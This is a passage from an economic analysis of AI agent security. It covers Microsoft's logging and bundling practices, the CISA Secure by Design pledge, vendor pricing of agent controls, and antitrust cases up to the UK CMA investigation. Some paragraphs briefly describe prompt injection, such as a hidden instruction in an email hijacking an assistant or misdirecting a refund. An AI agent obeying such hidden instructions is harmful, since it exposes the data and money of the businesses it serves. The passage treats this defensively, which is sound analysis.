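The log was worth having, but customers also had to know how to use it. The State Department had spent three years learning to recognise suspicious access to its mailboxes. Its detection rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have passed for normal. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. If Microsoft had given the log to every customer in 2022, most would probably still have missed the intruders, but they could have worked out afterwards what the intruders had read.

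The State Department's purchase of premium logging also protected other organisations. The department's alert led Microsoft to 21 other victims, few if any of which had bought the same log. Customers have no reason to count this benefit to others when deciding whether to buy premium logging, so too few will buy it even if each correctly judges its own risk.

The State Department had paid for one of Microsoft's best security packages, but intruders still stole its emails. No licence would have kept them out, because the weakness was in Microsoft's own handling of keys. Customers couldn't see that weakness or pay to have it fixed, only pay for a log that might reveal a resulting intrusion. The Board blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management, but it didn't claim that Microsoft neglected its keys because it earned money from logs.

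In July 2023, within days of disclosing the intrusion and after talks with CISA, Microsoft announced that customers with standard auditing would get more than 30 types of log data previously reserved for the premium tier. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Its wider security reforms came later.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud providers log every access to customers' business data, including their own, keep the logs for at least six months and charge nothing extra for them. Cherry (2024), in *Lessons from the Cyber Safety Review Board’s Mar. 2024 Report on Microsoft*, advised customers to ask for all log data and the tools to analyse it without having to buy premium products.

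MailItemsAccessed wasn't a damaged good in the strict sense, since collecting and storing a log costs money. But Microsoft's quick decision to give it away suggests that the company could afford to, and that it had withheld the log mainly to sell the premium tier. Customers had been free to demand the log for years, but public embarrassment and government pressure seem to have changed Microsoft's mind.

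### What became of the Secure by Design pledge

CISA tried to get the whole industry to make this change. In May 2024, it announced that 68 large software makers had signed a voluntary pledge, part of the Secure by Design campaign it had started a year earlier. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, products should come with multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password), logging and single sign-on at no extra cost.

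Signatories of CISA's pledge promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, the removal of whole classes of flaws, and better evidence of intrusions for customers. Including logs and single sign-on in a product's basic version is only suggested as a way to meet these goals, and each company decides how to show progress. So a vendor could sign, make progress in other ways and keep charging extra for single sign-on. CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify that companies keep it.

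CISA's secure-by-design pledge was weak partly because software companies wanted it that way. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had resisted the original version, which contained firmer commitments, and that companies accused the agency of trying to regulate them. Some people in government still thought the campaign was working. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the campaign, claimed halfway through the first year that the pledge had "exceeded expectations".

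All three of its senior advisers then left CISA, Cable at the end of the Biden administration and Zabierek and Lord in 2025. By then more than 250 companies had signed. The agency's acting director said its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. In November 2026 Zabierek and Lord started the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit that plans to measure software security and push for different incentives.

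The pledge itself survives, with 367 signatories on CISA's list in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). In its review of vulnerabilities the following month, CISA again urged vendors to build security in. Bright Defense, which sells security reviews, suggests that buyers use the list as a starting point for questioning vendors. That seems reasonable, but a buyer can learn little from the signature alone, because a careless vendor can sign just as easily.

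### How vendors sell controls for agents

Vendors of AI agents now face the same choice between building safety in and selling it as a paid feature. Microsoft's main paid product for controlling agents is Agent 365, which went on sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft describes it as a "control plane", a central place from which a company can manage agents made by Microsoft and others.

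Agent 365 starts with a registry that lists the company's agents. A retailer might learn from it that the marketing department has been running an agent nobody in IT had heard of. Each agent can have its own identity, much like an employee's account, so the retailer can let its refund agent read orders but not payroll. Dashboards show which people, data and other agents each agent connects to. Microsoft's security products can raise an alert if an agent behaves suspiciously, or stop it from sharing confidential data.

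These security features do not make the underlying model less likely to misread an order, and an agent's entry in a registry does not show that the agent is safe.

Microsoft expects customers to pay for this kind of safety, and it uses their worry about agents to sell upgrades. In an announcement to the companies that resell and install its software, it offered credit for additional revenue from Agent 365 and from E7, a suite that includes Agent 365 at a discount. For customers who already use Copilot but lack Microsoft's more expensive security package, it told these companies to start with Agent 365 "to address immediate agent security, governance, and visibility needs" and to present the security package at the same time.

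At $15 per user per month, a control console would bring in $18 million a year from 100,000 users, before costs. Customers can see what the console does, so they are more likely to pay for it than for a safer model.

Other vendors divide their controls differently. The table gives examples of which controls they included and which they charged extra for on the dates shown. Plans change often, so some entries, especially the older ones, may be out of date.

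| Vendor | Comes with the agent product | Costs more or needs a higher plan |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (May 2026) | Injection filters in Copilot Studio; standard logs of Copilot activity | Agent 365's registry, access rules for each agent and threat monitoring |
| Google (late 2025) | A console for viewing and auditing agents in Gemini Enterprise | Heavy use of Model Armor, a filter for prompt injection and other risks; storage of detailed data-access logs |
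| OpenAI (October 2025 to February 2026) | Open-source filters and human approval steps for agents built with AgentKit | Compliance logs for ChatGPT; at its launch, Lockdown Mode, which restricts connections that an attacker could use to extract data |
| Anthropic (late 2025) | Permission prompts in Claude Code, and a sandbox that confines what it can reach | Audit logs and bulk access to activity records, in the Enterprise plan |
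| Salesforce (2025) | Agentforce's filters and permission settings | Detailed event monitoring; storage for the record of prompts and responses |
| ServiceNow (2025) | Permission settings of the underlying platform | The agents themselves and their injection filter, in the "Plus" packages |

The products aren't directly comparable. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, for instance, while Agentforce mostly serves sales and customer service. ServiceNow also has AI Control Tower, a console for agents from several vendors, but doesn't publish its prices, so a buyer has to request a quote to learn how much the controls add to the price.

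Permission limits and some protection against prompt injection usually come with the agent, while detailed records of what it did more often cost extra. This is better than the reverse for a small retailer with nobody to read logs, because a filter works automatically. It also makes commercial sense, because an agent that anyone could hijack on the cheapest plan would soon damage the vendor's reputation, while customers on that plan are unlikely to notice that the logs are missing until they need them.

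But without logs, customers on cheaper plans can't check whether the filter works. If a refund goes to the wrong card, the retailer can't tell from the payment record alone whether the agent misread the order or obeyed a hidden instruction. Putting logs in a higher tier therefore weakens the second condition for the buyers least able to afford testers. It also protects the vendor, since customers who can't trace a failure to the agent have less reason to leave at renewal.

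The worry that vendors profit from their own flaws applies only partly to agent consoles, because a company with forty agents from six vendors needs a list of them and a way to switch them off, however well each one is built. The worry applies more to threat monitoring. If models reliably ignored hidden instructions, customers would have less reason to pay for software that watches for agents obeying them. A vendor that sells both the agent and the monitoring would lose some revenue by solving the problem, though nobody yet knows how to solve it completely.

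A bigger difficulty is that the reward can go to the wrong company. Genspark has connected its AI agents to Microsoft's Agent 365 so that its customers' IT departments can manage them. If Genspark spent heavily on making its agents resist prompt injection, those customers would be safer, but Microsoft would collect the same $15 per user. The fee is for supervising agents, and a vendor can earn it without having the safest agent or, in principle, any agent.

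Vendors of safer agents might still gain by including full logs in the base plan, because customers could then see how rarely those agents fail. A vendor whose agent fails often would have more to lose by copying the offer. A retailer could therefore treat free, complete logs as mild evidence in an agent's favour, but it shouldn't infer much from their absence, because vendors of good agents also charge extra for logs when large companies are willing to pay.

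## How bundle pricing affects the choice of a safer rival

A retailer may know which of two AI assistants is safer and still buy the other one because it costs much less as part of a suite. The retailer is free to choose the safer assistant, but bundling increases how much better that assistant has to be to justify its price.

Bundling takes two main forms. In mixed bundling, customers can buy the products together at a discount or separately at full price. Microsoft sells its E7 suite this way. In pure bundling, the products come only as a package.

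Microsoft used to tie its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, meaning it sold Copilot only to companies with a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). This did little to keep out rival assistants, because a company could have Microsoft 365 without Copilot. On 1 December 2026 Microsoft began selling Copilot on its own. Companies still need a Microsoft 365 licence to use it inside Outlook and Teams or to let it draw on their emails and meetings, according to Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026).

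From the same date, resellers' new licences for Copilot Business, the version for small companies, started to come with usage-based billing switched on by default and a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, according to TrustedTech's *The Ultimate List of Microsoft 365 Promotions and Discounts* (2026). The change is reaching some countries later. At a cent per credit, the limit allows up to $40 of extra spending, nearly twice the $21 licence. An administrator can change the limit at no charge, but a company that keeps the default can use Microsoft's more advanced agent features immediately, while it would have to set up a rival's.

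### What a rival has to beat in Microsoft's E7

E7 combines four products that Microsoft also sells separately. SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) lists their monthly prices per user: $60 for E5, which contains the office software and most of the security tools; $30 for Copilot; $12 for Entra Suite, which controls access to a company's systems; and $15 for Agent 365, the console for supervising agents. E7 costs $99.

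| What the buyer wants | Price bought separately | If it takes E7 instead |
|---|---|---|
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | Pays $9 more and gets Entra Suite and Agent 365 |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite | $102 | Pays $3 less and also gets Agent 365 |
| E5, Entra Suite and Agent 365 | $87 | Pays $12 more and gets Copilot |
| All four | $117 | Pays $18 less |

E7 includes E5, Copilot, Entra Suite and Agent 365, and it costs $3 less than the first three bought separately. A buyer that bought those three and used another company's console instead of Agent 365 would pay $3 more than for E7 even if the console were free.

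For a buyer that already wants everything except Copilot, adding Copilot costs $12 per user per month. A rival assistant at $30 would bring the total to $117, so it would have to be worth $18 more than Copilot. For a company with 10,000 users, that difference is $2.16 million a year. The rival would have to charge $12 to match E7 on price.

Safety alone will seldom be worth that much. Suppose Copilot exposed the company to a 10% chance each year of a $10 million breach, and the rival eliminated that risk. The added safety would be worth about $1 million a year, less than half of what the company would give up, so the rival would also have to be more useful.

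The $18 is probably an upper estimate for many buyers. *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* (Miller, 2026) puts the saving on the full suite at $15, which implies that E5 customers pay about $9 for Entra Suite after a discount that Microsoft offers them but doesn't publish. At $9, the rival's handicap falls to $15 per user, or $1.8 million a year, and adding Agent 365 leaves the bill unchanged instead of lowering it.

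The handicap also depends on how much the buyer wants the other products. A company that has no use for Entra Suite or Agent 365 pays $90 for E5 with either assistant, so the rival has no handicap. If a company values those two products at $14 together, E7 adds them for $9, and the rival has to be worth only $5 more than Copilot. Miller's firm has seen little customer interest in Entra Suite since it went on sale in July 2024, so the handicap may be closer to $5 than to $18 for many buyers.

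Discounts can make the handicap larger. For part of 2026, resellers could offer 15% off E7 on annual orders of 100 to 9,999 seats. This reduced the suite's price to $84.15, less than the $87 list price of its components without Copilot, although Microsoft was also discounting E5 at the time. TrustedTech reports that these promotions ended on 30 September. Some customers have also paid much less than list price for Copilot alone. At one university campus, the price fell from $360 to $216 per user per year in December 2025, according to CU Anschutz's *Microsoft 365 Copilot License Price Drop* (2026).

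This arithmetic doesn't fully cover the refund agent, because E7 covers supervising agents, while a company that builds its own agents to serve customers pays separately for the work they do. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, costs $200 a month for 25,000 credits, according to SAMexpert. A rival's refund agent therefore competes with a Copilot Studio agent that also costs money whenever it runs. Until the end of 2026, a company that buys at least 300 new E7 seats and five of these credit packs through a reseller can get five more packs free, worth about $1,000 a month. That saving is small compared with the E7 bill, which would be at least $29,700 a month.

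Specialist vendors faced a more direct threat in October 2025, when Microsoft added its sales, customer service and finance assistants to Copilot at no extra charge. Each had been a $20 add-on (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Before the change, a company selling a similar customer service assistant for $20 was competing for Copilot's customers at the same price as Microsoft. Afterward, it had to persuade them to pay $20 for something they already had.

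Most of Microsoft's customers had not bought Copilot when E7 went on sale. By April 2026 Copilot had about 20 million paid seats, compared with more than 450 million for Microsoft 365, according to SAMexpert. In most companies, the alternative to a rival assistant was therefore no assistant. SAMexpert thinks Microsoft created E7 partly because so few customers were buying Copilot, since it had earlier added Teams Phone and Power BI Pro to E5 when few customers bought them separately. The firm advises companies on negotiating with Microsoft, so it has some interest in a sceptical reading, but Copilot's low sales support that reading.

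### Gemini in Google's office suite

In January 2025, Google went further than Microsoft by including its Gemini assistant in the Business and Enterprise plans of Workspace, its office suite. It stopped selling Gemini as an add-on and changed the plans' prices (Google, 2025). A customer on the Business Standard plan had been paying $32 a month for Workspace with Gemini. The new price was $14, which was $2 more than Workspace alone had cost, according to Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025).

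This is pure bundling for customers on these plans, because they pay for Gemini whether or not they use it. Before the change, a rival assistant at $30 per user per month had to be worth $10 more than Gemini at $20. Afterwards, it had to be worth $30 more. For a company with 200 users, the extra cost of choosing the rival rose from $24,000 to $72,000 a year.

The Gemini features in Workspace mostly draft, summarise and take notes, so the price change mattered less for agents that act with little supervision. But a company that gets used to one vendor's assistant may well consider that vendor first when it wants an agent.

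A small company that uses Google Workspace already has Google's assistant at no extra charge. Copilot can connect to Google's files and calendars, so the company could keep Workspace and add Copilot Business for $21 a month, but it would be paying for a second assistant. Microsoft also sells Copilot bundled with its Business Standard office suite for $23.50, according to its *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. The company would get Microsoft's office software for only $2.50 more than Copilot alone, which gives it a reason to drop Google's.

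### Why vendors bundle

Economists long doubted that a company with a monopoly could gain by forcing a second product on its customers. Suppose one vendor sells the only office suite, which is worth $60 a month to each user and costs nothing to copy. The vendor also makes an agent worth $30. A rival makes a safer agent worth $40 that works with or without the suite. Each agent costs $20 to run.

If the vendor sells its products separately, it charges $60 for the suite. The lowest price it can charge for its agent is $20. At that price, customers would be $10 better off, so the rival can charge just under $30 for its own agent and win every agent sale. The vendor earns $60 per user and the rival earns about $10.

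Now suppose the vendor sells the suite only with its own agent. The package is worth $90 to customers, but they could refuse it and buy the rival's agent alone. The rival would cut its price to as little as $20 to win them, leaving them $20 better off. The vendor therefore can't charge more than $70 for the package. After paying $20 to run the agent, it earns $50, $10 less than before.

Chicago school economists used the single-monopoly-profit argument to defend tying. According to this argument, a monopolist can already charge what its suite is worth, so it gains nothing by also forcing a worse agent on its customers. It should even welcome a safer rival agent that needs the suite to work, because customers will then pay more for the suite.

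But the rival sells nothing while customers take the package. A customer with the package already has an agent worth $30 and would pay only $10 more for the safer one, which costs $20 to run. If the rival also has fixed costs, such as researchers' salaries, it will eventually close. The vendor can then charge $90 for the package and earn $70, which is $10 more than it earned when it sold the products separately. Customers lose both the $10 they used to gain and the option of a safer agent.

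Whinston (1989) gave the first formal proof that tying can be profitable in this way, in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*. Garces (2012) points out in *An Introduction to Whinston’s Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston* that the second market must have fixed entry costs and imperfect competition for this to work. The vendor must also commit to the tie, because it loses money until the rival leaves.

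The result usually fails if the agent is useless without the suite and no other company makes a suite, because the vendor then profits from a good rival agent. *Tying with Network Effects* shows that the result holds again if there is even an inferior alternative to the suite. Office software plausibly meets this condition, because there are several suites and many companies strongly prefer the one they have.

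A bundle seems less likely to drive the largest AI developers out of the market, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models in many other ways, including to Microsoft for use in Copilot. Whinston's argument is more worrying for a small company that sells only a console for agents or only a customer service agent. If that company closes, its better safety methods may disappear too.

A bundle can also hurt a rival without driving it out. *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) studies a vendor with market power in two products and a rival that has only one of them. Suppose customers' valuations of a suite and of an agent are independent and each spread evenly from $0 to $60, and neither product costs anything to supply. If the vendor sells the two separately, its best price is $30 for each, which earns it a total of $30 per potential customer. A rival with an equally good agent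 could charge slightly less than $30 and earn almost $15 per potential customer.

If the vendor sells its suite and agent only as a package, even at the same total price of $60, the rival can win only customers who would give up the suite to get its agent. The rival's most profitable price drops to $20, and its earnings drop to about $9. If the vendor charges about $49, the most profitable package price without a rival, an entrant can earn only about $6.50. Without a rival, selling the package raises the vendor's earnings from $30 to just under $33. This is why Nalebuff considers the gain from keeping rivals out much larger than the gain from better pricing.

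E7 is a mixed bundle, so its effect should be weaker, but Microsoft also sets the prices of the separate products. If it raised Entra Suite's price by $5, the rival assistant's handicap would grow from $18 to $23 even if E7's price stayed the same. Schwartz and Vincent (2008), in *Quantity “Forcing” and Exclusion*, conclude that a vendor can profitably exclude rivals by rewarding large purchases if production has big economies of scale and buyers can't coordinate. Each buyer saves money by taking the discount, though all of them might be better off if enough refused it to keep the rival in business. Schwartz and Vincent leave open whether discounts across several products are the most effective way to exclude rivals.

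Bundles also have an innocent explanation. In 1999 Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed that large bundles can be an efficient way to sell software, because customers disagree much more about the value of each feature than about the value of the whole. Suppose a vendor has 100 features, and the value a customer places on each one is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. If the vendor sells the features separately, the best price is 50 cents each. Half the customers then buy each feature, and the vendor earns $25 per customer. But nearly all customers value the full set at between $44 and $56. If the vendor charges $45 for everything, about 96% of customers buy it and the vendor earns about $43 per customer. Most customers also get features they would have gone without at 50 cents each.

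Bundling works less well when some customers, often large companies, value every feature more than others do. It also requires that supplying a feature to one more customer cost almost nothing. That is nearly true of Agent 365's list of agents but not of an assistant that uses expensive computing for every request, which may be why Microsoft charges separately for the heaviest uses of Copilot.

### How a bundle can make customers safer

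By the same reasoning, bundles could improve safety. Companies often undervalue security features until they have had a breach. A company that thinks Agent 365 is worth $5 won't buy it separately for $15, but if it buys the E7 bundle for the other three products, it gets Agent 365 anyway. Microsoft also gives all its cloud customers a free basic version, which assigns identities to agents and lists the ones that exist. More companies will therefore have the tools, although they won't be protected until somebody configures them.

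Products from one vendor can also be easier to secure together. Copilot follows the permissions a company has already set in Microsoft 365, and its prompts and responses go into the company's existing records. If an employee leaves, closing one account can remove access to email, files and Copilot. A rival assistant may need its own connection to the mailbox, its own permissions and a separate log. Staff can misconfigure each connection, an attacker can steal its credentials, and an update by one vendor can break a safeguard that depends on the other.

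Microsoft makes this argument to sell E7. Judson Althoff, the head of its commercial business, writes in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* that customers "do not want multiple tools stitched together". The announcement gives figures for adoption but none for breaches or mistakes. The argument is plausible, especially for small companies without security staff, but measuring the benefit would require incident data from similar companies with and without the bundle.

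Closer integration can also increase the damage from a successful attack. Copilot can draw on emails, chats, documents, sales records and business reports. An attacker who takes control of an assistant with all that access, through an instruction hidden in one email, can reach much more than they could through an agent that sees only refund requests. A shared permission system helps only if the company uses it to restrict what each agent can reach.

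### How it can make them less safe

A price disadvantage can also make it pointless to find out which product is safer. In the earlier testing example, a company could justify spending $80,000 on tests because choosing the safer of two equally priced agents would save it $60,000 a year. Suppose that company has 200 users and is instead choosing between Copilot in E7 and a rival assistant at $30.

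With the full $18 handicap, the rival costs $43,200 more a year, so the company would choose Copilot without tests. It would switch only if tests favoured the rival, and would then gain $16,800 a year. The tests have an even chance of favouring the rival, so they are now worth $8,400 a year, or $25,200 over the contract, and the company shouldn't pay $80,000 for them. With 278 or more users and the same amount at stake, the handicap would exceed $60,000 a year and the tests would be worth nothing, because no result could justify choosing the rival.

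Bundling therefore weakens both the third condition and the second, that buyers can tell which agents are safer. Companies that don't test agents can't reward a vendor for improvements, and they produce no results for other buyers to learn from. Sales tactics may add to the problem. SAMexpert says Microsoft's salespeople have taken E7 directly to senior executives, bypassing the IT and procurement staff who would normally examine the product.

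A company can avoid some of this extra cost by buying separately for different groups of employees. It could buy E7 for most of its staff, and buy the other three products plus a safer assistant, for $117 per user per month, for the 500 people who handle payments. The extra $18 per user per month would come to $108,000 a year for those 500 people, rather than $2.16 million for all staff. Miller recommends that most organisations start with a small deployment of E7 for heavy AI users, which would also leave room to try alternatives, but expects Microsoft to press customers eventually to license it for everyone.

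Bundles may also expose many companies to the same failure at once. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers had created a monoculture, in which a single attack could spread to nearly every machine. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, but the danger was real. The stolen key in the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion could have opened essentially any mailbox on the service.

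Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure every year. If they use different agents that fail independently, about ten companies will have a failure in a typical year. If they all use one agent and the failure comes from a shared flaw, most years will have no failures, but in one year out of a hundred all 1,000 companies will fail together. Both cases average ten failures a year, but a simultaneous failure is likely to do more harm, because there are too few specialists to help everyone and companies can't turn to suppliers that still work.

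An individual company has a 1% risk in both cases, so it has no reason to pay more for an unusual agent. The benefit of variety goes mostly to others, which makes it another externality.

In 2009, Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied that the monoculture argument was too simple. They argued that a monoculture could be a sensible defence if software automatically varied the internal details of each copy, because attacks that depend on those details would then fail on most machines. Uniform systems are also easier to configure and repair. If one widely used agent has a 0.5% risk of failure and the alternatives have 1%, moving users of the alternatives to it would halve their average number of failures.

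Automatic variation is unlikely to help much against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction in ordinary language may work on every copy of a model however the software arranges its memory. Quick repairs are a better reason to favour a common agent, provided the vendor knows how to fix the flaw.

Choosing a rival may not add much variety either, because few developers supply the underlying models. A company that rejects Copilot for an assistant built on Claude may get better permissions and filters, but Copilot uses Claude too, so a flaw in Claude could affect both products. Specialist products can also become common points of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in companies that had chosen CrowdStrike over the security tools in Microsoft's suite.

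## What competition authorities have decided about software bundles

Competition authorities can make a vendor sell its products separately, which could shrink the price disadvantage that a safer rival faces. Authorities in the United States and Europe have challenged Microsoft's bundles since the 1990s. They won many legal arguments, but the remedies often did little to change what customers used. The UK's competition regulator is now considering rules for the suite that includes Copilot.

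### Internet Explorer and Windows

In the 1990s Microsoft built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, which ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. The US government sued in 1998, arguing that Microsoft did this to protect Windows. If programmers wrote applications to run on Netscape's rival browser, those applications would work on any operating system, and customers would no longer need Windows.

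The trial court relied on figures showing that Internet Explorer's share of browser use rose from about a fifth at the start of 1997 to about half by August 1998. Computer makers could also install Netscape, but Microsoft didn't let them remove Internet Explorer, and including two browsers led to more confused customers and more support calls.

The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ruled that Microsoft's tying of Internet Explorer to Windows was illegal under a strict rule that condemns tying by a company with market power, whatever the benefits. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to apply that rule to platform software. The rule depends on whether customers want the two products separately, and the court thought this test penalised innovation. The first carmaker to include a starter motor would have failed it, because starter motors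 had until then been sold separately. The court sent the claim back for a fuller inquiry, in which the government would have to show that the harm to competition outweighed the benefits of integration.

The same court still held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Among other things, Microsoft had mixed the browser's code with Windows code and left the browser out of the tool for removing programs. Microsoft claimed that integration had general benefits but gave no specific justification for either step. A vendor that defended a built-in agent on security grounds would need a more specific justification, such as evidence of which attacks the integration prevents.

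The government dropped the tying claim in September 2001, so no court decided it under the new test. The final settlement left the browser in Windows but let computer makers hide it and promote rivals. It also made Microsoft disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their programs work with Windows. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market in the following years and lost its lead only after Firefox and Chrome appeared. It is hard to say how much the settlement helped those two browsers.

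### Media Player and the version that hardly anyone bought

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected to another program built into Windows, the music and video player Windows Media Player. The Commission argued that companies publishing music and video would choose Microsoft's format because it was cheapest for them to use one that worked on nearly every computer. Their content would then attract more users to Media Player, even if a rival such as RealNetworks made a better player. Something similar could happen with agents if software companies build their best connections for the assistant that most customers already have.

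In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for withholding information from makers of rival server software, and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without Media Player. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the main findings in 2007.

Microsoft called the new version Windows XP N and charged the same for it as for the full one. By 2006 it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies, compared with more than 35 million of the full version. Anyone could buy the full version and add RealPlayer for free, so XP N offered less for the same money. Its low sales therefore don't show that people preferred Media Player to its rivals.

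The Commission took a different approach to browsers in 2009, when Microsoft agreed to show European users of Windows a screen offering several browsers. From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed by mistake to show the screen to about 15 million users of Windows 7. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said its downloads from the screen fell to about 20,000 a day and rose to about 50,000 once Microsoft fixed the error. Mozilla wanted the screen to continue, but its figures suggest that many people will consider an alternative if they see it while setting up a computer. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 for breaking its promise.

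A choice screen would probably have less effect on agents than on browsers. Someone choosing a browser for their own computer can change it in a minute, but a company that changes its agent has to review a contract, set new permissions and retrain its staff.

### Teams and the price of leaving it out

In July 2020 Slack, which makes a messaging app for companies, complained to the Commission that Microsoft had tied a competing app, Teams, to its office suites. Teams grew from about 20 million daily users in November 2019 to 115 million in October 2020. The pandemic explains much of that growth, so these numbers don't measure the effect of the bundle alone. But many companies already had Teams through their office suites when they needed video calls.

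The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. In June 2024, it published its preliminary view that Microsoft had given Teams an unfair advantage since at least April 2019 by not letting customers choose whether to take it with their office software. Limits on how well rival apps worked with Microsoft's software may have increased that advantage.

Microsoft had already begun to separate the products. From October 2023 its large European customers could leave out Teams and save €2 per user per month, while Teams alone cost €5. The Commission thought this wasn't enough. Because leaving out Teams saved only €2, a rival app that cost €7 would still have had to be worth €5 more than Teams to attract a customer.

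In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft. Microsoft must sell its suites without Teams for roughly €1 to €8 less per user per month, depending on the suite. It had increased some of these discounts by half after rivals and customers commented on an earlier offer. Customers with long contracts can switch to the cheaper suites, and companies can move their Teams messages to another product. Microsoft also promised to let competing apps work better with its office software. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on interoperability and moving data last ten.

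The Commission didn't fine Microsoft or find that it had broken the law. But if Microsoft breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without having to prove the original abuse.

There is little public sign that the commitments have led customers to leave Teams. This isn't surprising, because they came more than five years after Slack's complaint. By then, many companies had years of meetings, files and habits in Teams, and a company that had signed a three-year contract in 2020 would have been well into its next one.

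The same remedy would make much difference to Copilot only if it came with a large discount. Microsoft would have to sell its E7 suite without Copilot for $69 so that a customer could add a $30 rival assistant and pay the same as for the full suite. The other products in the suite have a combined list price of $87.

### The UK investigation of Microsoft's business software

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a powerful technology company without proving that it broke the law. It must first give the company strategic market status (SMS), which requires "substantial and entrenched" market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity linked to the UK. The company's turnover must also exceed a threshold. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) explains that the regulator has to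 look at least five years ahead, so it must judge whether AI is likely to weaken or strengthen Microsoft's position.

Once the CMA has designated a company, it can impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company alone. These requirements can address harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas the remedies in the European cases arrived after Media Player and Teams had spread to most customers.

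The CMA's investigation of Microsoft, which opened on 14 May 2026, covers office suites, PC and server operating systems, databases, and security software. The office suites category includes the Copilot features in applications such as Outlook and Excel, and the assistant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. In May the CMA had not yet decided how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include, so it was less clear whether the investigation would cover Copilot Studio, which the retailer might use to build its refund agent.

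The CMA has described several ways Microsoft might limit customers' choices. The table applies them to a company that wants to use a rival's safer agent.

| The CMA's concern | What it could mean for the company |
|---|---|
| Bundles and discounts | It pays a penalty for leaving out Microsoft's agent |
| Technical design | The rival's agent can't use the company's emails and files as fully as Copilot can |
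| Defaults and presentation | Staff see Copilot in every document and have to go elsewhere for the alternative |
| Licensing terms on rival clouds | It pays more to run Microsoft's software on the cloud where it runs the rival's agent |

The regulator wants customers to be able to choose alternatives to bundled products "without any commercial penalty", including when Microsoft adds new tools to an existing suite. Read strictly, that would go further than the Teams commitments, because Microsoft would have to deduct the full price of whatever a customer leaves out.

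On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching. These include commercial practices and integration advantages that encourage customers to take more of Microsoft's products. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA is concerned that companies may not bother to buy an alternative to something their suite already contains. The CMA also plans to examine whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals have a "level playing field".

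These are still questions. The CMA hasn't found that Microsoft holds back rival assistants, and it has yet to choose any remedy.

#### Security software

The investigation matters for safety partly because it covers Microsoft's security products, including Entra ID, which checks who is logging in, and Defender, which looks for attacks. The CMA estimates that one of Microsoft's security suites had 20 to 30 million users in UK organisations in the 2025 financial year and brought in between $1 billion and $1.5 billion there. Microsoft's personal computer operating systems brought in less from UK organisations, between $500 million and $1 billion.

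Identity software is especially important for agents because it can determine which records an agent may open. If a vendor's identity software works better with its own agents, a company may have to choose between a safer agent from another vendor and tighter permissions. On 19 November the CMA also asked cloud developers for evidence about how they use identity and access software (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

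*UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) lists security software bundles among the issues on which the CMA might act. Selling security software separately could help a specialist with a better product, but it could also leave some customers less protected, because companies that undervalue security might take the lower price for the remaining bundle and buy no replacement.

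The CMA could reduce this risk by requiring Microsoft to give the discount only to customers who replace the product with a rival's. That would be harder to administer, and it would deny a saving to companies that have good reason to do without the product. But a discount designed for messaging apps may not suit security tools, because a company notices immediately when it lacks a messaging app and may not notice when it lacks a security tool.

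#### Microsoft's reply and its critics

Microsoft disagrees with the proposed designation. A spokesperson said that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them alongside competing services. In its formal response, which the CMA published on 2 December, the company argued that the proposed scope was too broad and that commercial success isn't evidence of entrenched market power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

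Microsoft has a point about success, because a company can win most customers simply by having the best product. Evidence about switching therefore matters more than market share, which is why the CMA commissioned research on switching. The claim about openness is harder to assess. A rival's assistant can connect to Microsoft's email and files, but it may get slower or less complete access than Copilot. The CMA could test this by comparing what each assistant can retrieve from the same mailbox. In June an Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026) told the CMA that Microsoft's office applications, security tools and AI services operate together, and asked it to assess them as a single system.

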